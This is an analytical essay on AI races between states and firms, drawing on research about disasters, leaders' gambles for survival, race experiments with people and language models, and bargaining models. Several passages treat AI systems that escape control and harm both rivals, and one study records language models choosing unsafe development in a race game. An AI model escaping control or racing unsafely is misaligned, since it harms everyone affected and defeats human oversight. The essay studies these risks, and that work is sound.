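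In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) combined international data on disasters with measures of democracy and of how well public institutions work. They found that more democratic countries had fewer people affected by disasters only where institutions worked well. Where institutions worked poorly, democracies seemed to do worse than dictatorships. They explain that elections and a free press help people demand protection, but officials still have to provide it. If the same is true for AI, a democracy whose regulator lacks staff and tools may be no safer than a well-run dictatorship.

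*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) analyzed floods around the world from 2000 to 2018. Its model predicted fewer deaths in countries with democracy, good institutions and peace, and a breakdown of peace raised predicted deaths especially strongly. In an article on the study, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) suggests that a free press exposes the corruption and mismanagement that leave a country unprepared. The model predicts deaths well, but this does not prove that changing a country's institutions would save as many lives as it implies.

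Industrial and transport accidents resemble AI accidents more closely, because people cause them. In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) studied such accidents in 98 countries. Less corrupt countries averaged 1.17 a year and more corrupt ones 2.58. With income, population and permanent differences between countries held constant, a one-point improvement on a 0-to-6 corruption scale was associated with roughly 9 to 12 percent fewer accidents.

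Two of Yamamura's explanations could apply to AI. Companies can bribe officials to ignore safety rules, and corrupt officials prefer new construction to maintenance because it offers more chances for bribes. Safety testing is like maintenance in that it costs money and produces nothing new to show off.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. More than half of the observations recorded no disaster, while a few large countries, including China and India, recorded many. A method meant to separate the effect of corruption from that of related factors gave estimates seven to ten times as large as those from a comparable simpler method. Yamamura also did not estimate the effect of democracy separately. The comparison within countries removes permanent features of their politics, so it cannot show whether dictatorships have more accidents.

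In *Storm autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu found that storms in island countries between 1950 and 2020 lowered a standard democracy score by about four percent in the following year. Some of the link between disasters and weak democracy may therefore exist because disasters weaken democracy.

None of these studies compares personalist rulers with other dictators, so they can't show whether the regimes that start the most disputes also have the most accidents. A researcher could test this by adding Weeks's categories to data on industrial disasters.

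Even then, accident records would have a serious weakness as a guide to AI. Rulers whose officials allow badly built schools don't send their own children to them. A record of such neglect shows indifference to other people's losses, but not how rulers would treat a danger to themselves. It should therefore predict limited AI accidents, such as those of 2026, better than it predicts a catastrophe that nobody could escape.

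### Accidents that governments hid

Disaster databases depend on what governments report, so a secretive regime can look safer than it is. Concealment also leaves other people running the same risks without knowing it.

| Accident | Government | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | Democracy | Ministers withheld the full technical report for thirty years |
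| Banqiao dam collapse, China, 1975 | Personalist, under Mao | Officials kept the details secret for many years |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, United States, 1979 | Democracy | A presidential commission reported publicly within about seven months |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, Soviet Union, 1986 | Machine | Moscow announced the accident only after radiation reached Sweden |

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26. Officials did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the town where most of the workers lived, until the following afternoon. On April 28 staff at a Swedish power station detected radiation from the explosion, and Soviet television broadcast a brief statement that evening. The secrecy went back to at least 1975, when a reactor of the same type had a serious accident near Leningrad. The authorities kept that accident from the public and shared little about it with operators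 elsewhere.

In Weeks's dispute data, "machines", autocracies in which a civilian party elite can punish the leader, are as cautious as democracies about using force. The Soviet Union was a machine, yet it built a dangerous type of reactor, hid its faults and delayed warning neighboring countries about the Chernobyl accident. The party elite could punish a leader for a foolish war, but it had little reason to expose a failure that would embarrass all its members. One country cannot establish a general pattern, but this case shows that a government can be cautious about war and still be careless about accidents.

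Local officials can have the same incentive. The 2008 earthquake in China's Sichuan province killed about 70,000 people, including nearly 10,000 schoolchildren, and destroyed about 7,000 classrooms. When parents protested about how the schools were built, Yamamura writes, officials offered them money to sign agreements not to raise the subject again. The central government told news organizations not to report on it. In Turkey, by contrast, the press attacked the government's poor planning after a series of disasters in the 1990s. Ahlbom and Povitkina credit this criticism with helping to improve the response to a 2003 earthquake.

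But competition can push democracies toward secrecy too. Windscale made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the government wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, so staff changed what they loaded into the reactor to produce more material for the bomb, which reduced the safety margins. A fire there in October 1957 spread radioactive material across Britain and into mainland Europe. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on the fire, partly because he feared it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain.

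## Would leaders who fear losing power gamble on AI as some gamble on war?

Macmillan had been prime minister for nine months when Windscale caught fire. His predecessor, Anthony Eden, had resigned, citing ill health, soon after Britain's attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal ended in humiliation. Eden retired in safety and later entered the House of Lords. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, attacked Tanzania in 1978, lost the war, and spent the rest of his life in exile.

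How much risk leaders take with their country can depend on what they expect to happen to them after they lose power. A leader who would otherwise fall gambles for resurrection by taking a risk that is bad for the country but might keep the leader in power. Some leaders have gambled on war this way. If leaders would do the same with AI, the governments to worry about would be those whose leaders are in trouble at home, and not all of these are personalist regimes.

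### Why a bad bet for the country can suit its leader

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats war as a problem of delegation. Citizens want their leader to fight only when it is worthwhile, but the leader knows much more about the likely outcome. Since citizens cannot check the leader's reasoning, they judge by results and remove leaders who do badly. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to take bigger risks.

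Suppose a war is going badly. If the leader makes peace now, the country loses 10 units and the leader has a 10 percent chance of staying in office. A desperate offensive has a 30 percent chance of success, in which case the country loses nothing and the leader stays in office. If it fails, the country loses 100 units and the leader loses office. On average, the country loses 70 units with the offensive, seven times as much as with peace. But if losing office is equally bad for the leader after either kind of defeat, the leader does better by attacking, which triples the chance of staying in office.

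The argument depends on this cap on the leader's loss. A leader who could retire quietly after a small defeat but would go to prison after a large one might well choose peace.

Downs and Rocke's leaders gamble partly because voters lack information. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders may gamble even when everyone is fully informed. In their model, a leader needs the support of more than half of a group, and a better outcome in the conflict makes each member more likely to give it. With a group of 200, their formula gives a leader a 24 percent chance of survival if each person's probability of support is 0.45. A gamble that is equally likely to change that probability to 0.35 or 0.55 leaves average support the same but raises the leader's chance of survival to 39 percent, because a leader who would probably lose anyway has less to lose from a fall in support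 than to gain from a rise. The same leader can be cautious when support is high. At 0.55, a gamble of the same size lowers the chance of survival from 76 to 61 percent.

Their main historical case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to keep them in power. The United States declared war in April. Germany lost, and in November 1918 the emperor fled to the Netherlands.

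### What happens to leaders who lose power

How bad it is to lose office depends largely on how it happens. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, studied 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. A regular exit follows the country's rules, as when a leader loses an election or retires. An irregular one breaks them, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. About 8 percent of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, jail or death within a year, against 80 percent of those who left irregularly. In the second group, 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died at their opponents' hands. (A small part of this contrast is true by definition, since an assassin removes a leader by killing him.)

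Goemans then estimated how international conflict changes the risk of each kind of exit. Defeat had no significant effect on regular exits but made irregular ones more likely. The table shows his estimates for a leader who came to power irregularly in a country that is part democracy and part dictatorship. A crisis here is a confrontation that stops short of full-scale war.

| What the leader did in the first year | Chance of irregular removal within five years |
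|---|---|
| Stayed at peace | 33% |
| Started a crisis and won | 19% |
| Started a crisis that ended in a draw | 21% |
| Started a crisis and lost | 37% |
| Started a war and lost | 62% |

For this leader a crisis looks like a good gamble, because winning helps a lot and losing hurts only a little, but war is much more dangerous. Goemans concludes that the findings refute Downs and Rocke's assumption that defeat leaves a leader no worse off. That may go too far, since the findings are averages, and a leader certain to fall anyway would still have little to lose. Leaders also choose which conflicts to start, so the figures do not show how leaders who stayed at peace would have fared if they had fought.

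Leaders get part of the benefit just by starting a conflict, even if they don't win it. Goemans suggests that officers who are away at the front cannot easily plot a coup. Amin's invasion of Tanzania began when he sent troops after mutinous soldiers who had fled across the border.

### Do safe rulers or frightened ones start more wars?

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) turned these findings into a model of when leaders make concessions. Leaders are more willing to accept a peaceful bargain if the result has little effect on their hold on office and if losing office is not too painful. Democratic leaders fit both conditions well, which helps explain why they rarely fight one another. Debs and Goemans report that the model also predicts which kinds of dictatorship become involved in wars.

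Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza found in 2004 that victory does not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office, which makes it hard to see why an insecure leader would want a war. Their later work, covering more than 80 years of conflict, distinguished between leaders by how they were likely to lose office. Those at high risk of forcible removal were more likely to start conflicts, while those likely to leave by regular means were less likely to. A president who expects to lose an election can look forward to a comfortable retirement, which a war could put at risk.

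This seems to conflict with Weeks's account, in which personalist rulers start disputes partly because they often survive defeat. Weeks infers that a ruler who is secure in office can risk fighting, whereas in Debs and Goemans's model such a ruler can risk backing down. The two accounts start from different decisions. Weeks asks what restrains a leader who wants something that force might win, while Debs and Goemans ask what makes a disappointing settlement unacceptable to a leader who has been offered one.

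Weeks and Goemans also measure different things. Weeks measures how likely a leader is to lose power after a defeat, while Goemans looks at what happens to leaders who lose it. Suppose defeat gives a party leader a 50 percent chance of losing power and a personalist ruler only a 20 percent chance. If the party leader would leave by regular means and the personalist ruler would not, Goemans's percentages imply a 4 percent chance of exile, jail or death for the party leader and a 16 percent chance for the personalist ruler, who is in more personal danger despite being more secure in office. Saddam Hussein kept power after his defeat in 1991, but after the invasion of 2003, American soldiers captured him and an Iraqi court sentenced him to hang.

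Researchers could test the two accounts by looking at when personalist rulers start disputes. If Weeks is right, these rulers should start them even in years when nobody threatens their rule. If fear of removal is the main cause, the disputes should cluster in years when a coup or revolt is likely. In that case, a ruler's current position at home would be a better warning sign of a gamble on AI than the type of regime, which may not change for decades.

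### Does AI offer leaders the same gamble?

A leader who gambles for resurrection is trying to recover from a failure. A defeated army surrenders on a known date, but a country can fall behind in AI for years without any such moment. The closest equivalent is a rival's sudden public success. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans blamed President Eisenhower, and Democrats campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap. Eisenhower still resisted demands for a huge increase in military spending, but he was in his second term and could not run again, so he did not have to fear losing the next election.

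In January 2025 the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model wiped almost $600 billion off the value of Nvidia in one day. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and nobody seriously suggested that he should lose office over it. He had been back in power for only a week, but a president could avoid blame later in a term too, because private companies build the models. Citizens who think their country is losing can blame the companies, the previous government or the export rules. A ruler who has promised success has fewer excuses. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its censors can influence whether citizens hear of a failure, but senior officials would hear of it anyway, and in a dictatorship they are usually the people who can remove the leader.

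Many kinds of AI project would also take too long to help a threatened leader. A ruler who expects a coup this month cannot wait two years for a data center, and surveillance software would help sooner. An AI program also doesn't send disloyal officers to a distant front, as a war can. But a leader can order the deployment of an existing system in a day. A government might skip the remaining tests on a military system or give it more freedom to act without human approval.

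Gambling of this kind therefore seems most likely during a war that a leader is already losing. Goemans and Fey list introducing a new weapon among the ways a leader can deliberately make an outcome more uncertain, and an untested AI system would serve that purpose as well as a submarine would. The leader would already face defeat, blame and a short deadline because of the war. To gamble on AI in peacetime, a leader would have to believe that a lead in AI would impress the public or the army before the next election or coup attempt.

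### When an accident could kill the leader too

A catastrophic AI accident could remove the limit on how much a leader personally loses from a failed gamble. A leader who ruins the country in a war may still escape abroad, but nobody could escape a catastrophe that killed everyone. Only the risk that the gamble adds matters to the leader's choice, since a danger that exists whoever leads would be there without the gamble too.

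The earlier leader has a 10 percent chance of staying in office with caution and 30 percent with a gamble. If staying in office is worth 1, a safe retirement 0 and death −10, caution is worth 0.1. If the gamble also adds a probability *q* of a catastrophe that kills the leader, it is worth 0.3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, so the leader should gamble only if *q* is below about 2 percent. A small risk of dying is therefore enough to deter a leader who can expect a safe retirement.

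Now suppose that the leader would be killed after losing power. Failure and catastrophe then have the same personal result, so the leader considers only the chance of staying in office and alive. That chance is 10 percent with caution and 0.3(1 − *q*) with the gamble, so this leader would gamble even if the risk of catastrophe for everyone else, *q*, were almost 67 percent. This is an extreme case, because it leaves out any concern for family, country or reputation, and most overthrown leaders survive. But it shows why the fear of a shared catastrophe may do least to restrain the rulers whom Goemans found to be in the most personal danger.

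A leader's belief about the risk matters as much as the true risk. The leader in the first case stops at a 2 percent risk only if he thinks the risk is that high. A leader who calls the danger a hoax, or whose advisers are afraid to mention it, will behave as if the cap were still in place.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

AI has no clear equivalent of defeat in war, but falling behind a rival comes closest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in that position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

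In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe choices. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

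At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a rival who is always safe |
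|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe development is hardly a mistake, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 90 percent, two players who always choose unsafe development lose almost all their earnings. Yet a player can still gain by cheating a little. One who made a single unsafe choice in nine rounds against a rival who made none would win, face a 10 percent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

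Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent versions, and found no difference in how often people chose unsafe development. A separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict how people played. They added the 10 percent version later, and people chose unsafe development more often in it. In the other analyses, which they had not planned in advance, the rival's last move was the best predictor. If a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching were more than 80 percent higher when the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

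The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move. When a player had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position matters equally whatever the players chose in the previous round, finds no general tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

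This is surprising because the game's rules give laggards a reason to gamble. Setbacks affect only players who win or tie, so a player who is sure to lose risks nothing by choosing unsafe development and earns more in every round. The game thus caps losses as in Downs and Rocke's theory. If people gambled readily whenever their losses were capped, the experiment should have shown it clearly.

### Can language models stand in for the players?

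In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared seven language models with people in the same game. People chose unsafe development in 56 percent of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development in 33 percent of rounds.

How the models responded to falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's head as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). This may be partly because unsafe choices had put the leaders ahead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose unsafe development 84 percent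 of the time when leading and 87 percent when last.

Pham and colleagues also tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its grasp of the game. It stated the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but a plausible series of moves does not prove that a model has tracked the race. The results are very weak evidence of how a real leader would behave. They could still matter if governments used models to simulate rivals in a crisis, because the choice of model and a sentence about personality could determine whether the simulated rival looked reckless.

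The human experiment is also a limited guide to how heads of government would behave. Its players were online volunteers, 44 percent of them from South Africa, who made quick decisions for small rewards. Leaders have advisers, years to prepare and long practice at competing for power, and people who reach high office may be unusually willing to take risks. The setback in the game harmed only the player who had it, so the experiment does not measure how people treat a danger to others. Most importantly, no player could lose a job or go to prison, so it does not test the fear of losing power. It is still useful evidence that ordinary people copy a rival's unsafe behavior.

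### Which laggards would gamble?

The experiment leaves out one reason a laggard might hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a risky technology. Each gains knowledge over time and can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Here *e* is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it is always below 1, so a disaster is worse than defeat.

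A state that is behind in the race holds back if it has little chance of winning, because deploying early would mostly add danger, or if it could accept its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think that Russia might. The dangerous case is a hostile laggard that is close enough to win if it takes the risk. Such a state may become more careful if it catches up, since it can then compete with an AI system it understands better. The leader may also take more risks if the laggard is reckless, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

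In the model, safety research that makes the technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states start using it before it is safe enough. Further improvements reduce the risk again. In one example, *e* is 0.3 and the states are in the safest equilibrium. If the probability of a disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can is above 20 percent, both states hold off while one is behind. Between about 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard holds off, and below 17 percent neither does.

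In this model, states care about national advantage, but *e* could also include what happens to the ruler personally. If losing the race would probably bring the government down, a ruler who expects prison or death afterward has a higher *e* than one who expects a safe retirement. A ruler who would be killed whether the country lost the race or AI caused a disaster has an *e* of 1, which is outside the range that Stafford and colleagues consider. Expected punishment after defeat would then matter in decisions about AI even without a war, but only if falling behind really threatened the ruler's position.

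Most personalist regimes are too far behind in AI for such a gamble to be dangerous. China is also behind, but it is much more capable than they are. Whether it would gamble depends on how much its leaders fear an American victory in the AI race and what they think that victory would do to them. China's regime type affects those fears but does not fully determine them.

### Companies that fall behind

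The theory may fit companies better than governments. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent money for homes, were bankrupt or close to it, so their owners had little left to lose. The government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money. Many associations made risky property loans, hoping to recover. When the loans failed, taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

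An AI company that is running out of money would meet most of the conditions for gambling that a government does not. It can go bankrupt, which is its equivalent of defeat. Investors can see its results and blame the chief executive, and they may lose patience within months. Losses are also limited, since shareholders cannot lose more than they invested and a dismissed chief executive usually leaves rich. If releasing a poorly tested model were such a company's only chance of survival, its managers would have the same reason to gamble as a leader who orders a desperate offensive. Alphabet and Meta have profitable advertising businesses, so they are less exposed to this pressure than a developer that has to keep raising money to pay for its computers.

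## Could rivals strike a bargain that spares them the race?

The United States and China both have a great deal to lose, unlike a failing company that may gamble because it has little left. If a race between them could end in catastrophe, both should prefer an agreement to racing. Wars raise the same puzzle, since most leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Political scientists have a well-developed account of why leaders fight anyway.

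### Why leaders fight when a deal would suit both

Two governments that knew how a war would end could divide the disputed territory as the war would have, without fighting, and both would be better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents governments from finding such a bargain.

Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A less than 0.7. Shares for A between 0.5 and 0.7 form the bargaining range, the deals both sides prefer to war. Its width, 0.2, is the total cost of the war.

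Fearon argued that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from settling within this range. One is private information that leaders have a reason to misrepresent. If B has secretly improved its army and would win with probability 0.7, it will refuse any share below 0.6. A doesn't know this and still demands at least 0.5, so their minimum shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. B could tell A the truth, but A would have little reason to believe it, because a weak B would make the same claim. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same bombers past American observers more than once to make its fleet look larger.

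The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose A is growing stronger and will soon have a 0.9 chance of winning a war. A will then refuse any share below 0.8, which leaves B at most 0.2, whereas B can get 0.3 by fighting now. A would promise to leave B more than 0.3, but nobody could make A keep the promise later.

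A and B could also bargain over a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy city. They could draw lots, giving A a 60 percent chance of the whole prize, and both would do better than by fighting. But the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### What a race creates as well as destroys

Now suppose that A and B are racing to build a powerful AI system worth 1. A would win with probability 0.6, but racing has a 0.2 chance of destroying everything. Racing is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they could develop the system slowly and safely together, any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 would leave both better off than racing.

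Racing also brings in money. Suppose each side earns 0.12 by selling the models it builds during the race, and the deal would forbid this work. A then demands at least 0.60 and B at least 0.44. These demands total 1.04, more than the prize is worth, so no deal is possible even though both sides know that racing has a one-in-five chance of ruining them. A deal would be possible again if it let them keep the safe commercial uses.

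| Commercial income each side keeps under the deal | Shares for A that both sides would accept |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 0.02 | Only 0.58 |
| 0.06 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.68 |

The main difference between bargaining over a war and bargaining over AI is that war mostly destroys value, while an AI race also creates it. Almost any peace leaves rivals something to share, but an agreement to limit AI has to make up for the benefits they give up. A ban on all advanced AI work would therefore be harder to negotiate than a limit on the most dangerous part of it.

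The example also assumes that delay does not reduce the prize's value. If delay reduced it to 0.75, no deal would be possible, even with no commercial income at stake, because the two sides would together want at least 0.80. The range of possible deals also depends on how dangerous leaders believe the race is. If both put the chance of disaster at 2 percent, they would together want at least 0.98, leaving almost nothing to gain from an agreement.

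### When neither side knows who is ahead

Rivals cannot tell from outside what a data center is running, so both can easily overestimate their chances of winning. If A and B each believed they had a 65 percent chance of winning the race above, each would demand 0.52, and the range of bargains both would accept would disappear even without commercial income.

Proving one's strength is also riskier in an AI race than in a traditional arms race. A government can parade a missile without showing anyone how to build it, but an AI developer that explains its training method may lose its lead.

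More openness might not make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that learn each other's capabilities can become more reckless. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reconsider this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and find that revealing capabilities has opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they discover that they are close.

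Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck, as in real research, and find that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer unless a small lead is nearly certain to win. They also allow the loser's technology to cause harm, which usually makes the race more dangerous because teams that are behind take more risks and each side relies on the other's precautions.

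### How much trust would an agreement need?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both hold, the race would be so dangerous that each side would rather hold back, provided the other did too.

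This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which a government races only because it fears that its rival will. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both have a reason to cheat on any agreement.

The paper's illustration gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, the paper gives it 2 and its rival 0, but these two payoffs appear to be swapped, since they would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With 0 for the side that holds back and 2 for its rival, a government should hold back if it believes the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be better than even.

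Inspections can themselves make a country less secure. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also argue that agreements work best when military uses of a technology are easy to tell from civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy.

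AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the very largest data centers and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence, which does not exist. Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now that companies build enormous data centers for ordinary customers. They also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

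Its other suggestions include independent auditors, controls built into chips, and whistleblowers. These would not work equally well everywhere. An American engineer could report a secret project to a newspaper, but an engineer in a dictatorship might go to prison for it. The more open country would be more likely to get caught if it cheated, so it would have good reason to insist on stricter inspections of the other.

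### Promises that a decisive lead would break

If one country gained a decisive military advantage, nobody could force it to keep its earlier promises. Its rivals might otherwise have accepted its lead in return for a share of the wealth, but they could not count on receiving that share. This is the most severe form of the commitment problem, and it gives a country that is falling behind a reason to attack while it still can.

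Katzke and Futerman think an American project to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were very close, and a race that close would leave neither side time to spare for safety.

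Spying creates another dilemma for the United States. If China can steal the results, it keeps up and the United States gains little from hurrying. If American security prevents theft, China has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might prefer a limited strike, with hackers or conventional weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones. They also cite a war game about advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked.

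The risk depends on how suddenly power shifts. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises only from 0.6 to 0.65. A will then demand at least 0.55, which could leave B as much as 0.45, so B has much less reason to fight today for 0.3. Each small step gives the two sides another chance to bargain. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably let rivals keep up, and that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid leap. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads in AI are short-lived, the danger of preventive war and the reward for racing are both much smaller.

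AI might make promises easier to trust. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments. Better lie detection could show whether a leader meant to keep a treaty, and a developer might build a system that refused to help one country subdue another. But these tools would have to exist before anyone gained a decisive lead, and a rival would have to believe they worked.

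### Can the leader share its lead?

Countries can divide much of what AI produces, including money, medicines and access to models, but not military supremacy, because two countries cannot each dominate the other. Under an agreement, the rivals would have to control the most dangerous systems jointly or forbid them, or one side would have to accept second place.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine the last of these possibilities. In their model, a leader and a laggard do research that brings steady benefits but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces a transformative AI system, which rewards whoever builds it first and harms the other. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery with it each time the leader makes a new one. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

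When the stakes are high and ordinary AI is fairly profitable, such a bargain works only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one example, a deal is possible when the gap is two discoveries. When the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and when it is three or more, the leader is too confident to share anything. If losing the race is much less harmful, the leader refuses a deal whatever the gap, so higher stakes can make an agreement more likely.

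Stafford and Trager also find cases in which sharing knowledge works but paying the laggard to stay out does not. A paid laggard falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this, so it refuses the money at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. In some cases the deal survives even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, because an accident could expose the secret work and the laggard would then face the consequences.

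One historical example of such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within about a decade, objected that they would get nothing in return, so the final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some research suggests that countries receiving such help are more likely to seek a bomb, although joining the treaty seems to make a weapons program less likely.

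A similar deal over AI would face at least three problems. The laggard would have to accept that its rival would reach transformative AI first. The model ends at that point, so it does not cover how the winner would then behave. AI knowledge also leaks quickly, which leaves the leader with less to offer. And a country too far behind to be offered a deal has a reason to race until it is close enough to get one. Access to chips might be a better offer than knowledge, because the United States can withhold chips.

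In the model, agreement is also impossible if ordinary AI is too profitable. This is the same obstacle as the forbidden income of 0.12, and the sums companies are spending suggest it is large.

### When fear of disaster is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its system then has a 15 percent chance of escaping control and harming both. A state that pauses takes full precautions.

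The outcome depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. The table shows what the paper's formulas imply for two equally capable states, with the harm from a catastrophe given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Conditions | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
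| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, the states face a trust dilemma and could either both race or both pause. Unequal states may choose differently from each other. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both made the same choice, there is a range (about 1.4 to 3.6 in the first case) in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

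The size of the catastrophe matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a state that pauses makes its own system safe. But the word "moratorium" is misleading, because a state that pauses in this model loses only speed and can still win the whole prize. Suppose instead that a pause meant giving up superintelligence, and that a state racing alone was sure to get it. If the prize is worth 1, racing alone would then be worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe, so a state would hold back only if that harm was above about 5.7. Human extinction might well be that bad, but a leader who put the risk at 1 percent would hold back only if the harm was above 99.

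Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly expect racing to do great harm, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is better evidence about the views of scientists and the public than about those of heads of government. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, accepts that current spending and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the harms.

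The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask a similar question about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can either race or stay level with safety research.

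If the risk is low, a firm gains by racing whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, the leader gains by slowing down even when its rival races. In between, each firm does best by copying the other. The boundaries between these ranges depend on how fast safety research advances. If it advances at half the firms' top speed, for example, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale of risk. At nine-tenths of top speed, it runs from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because firms give up less by waiting for it.

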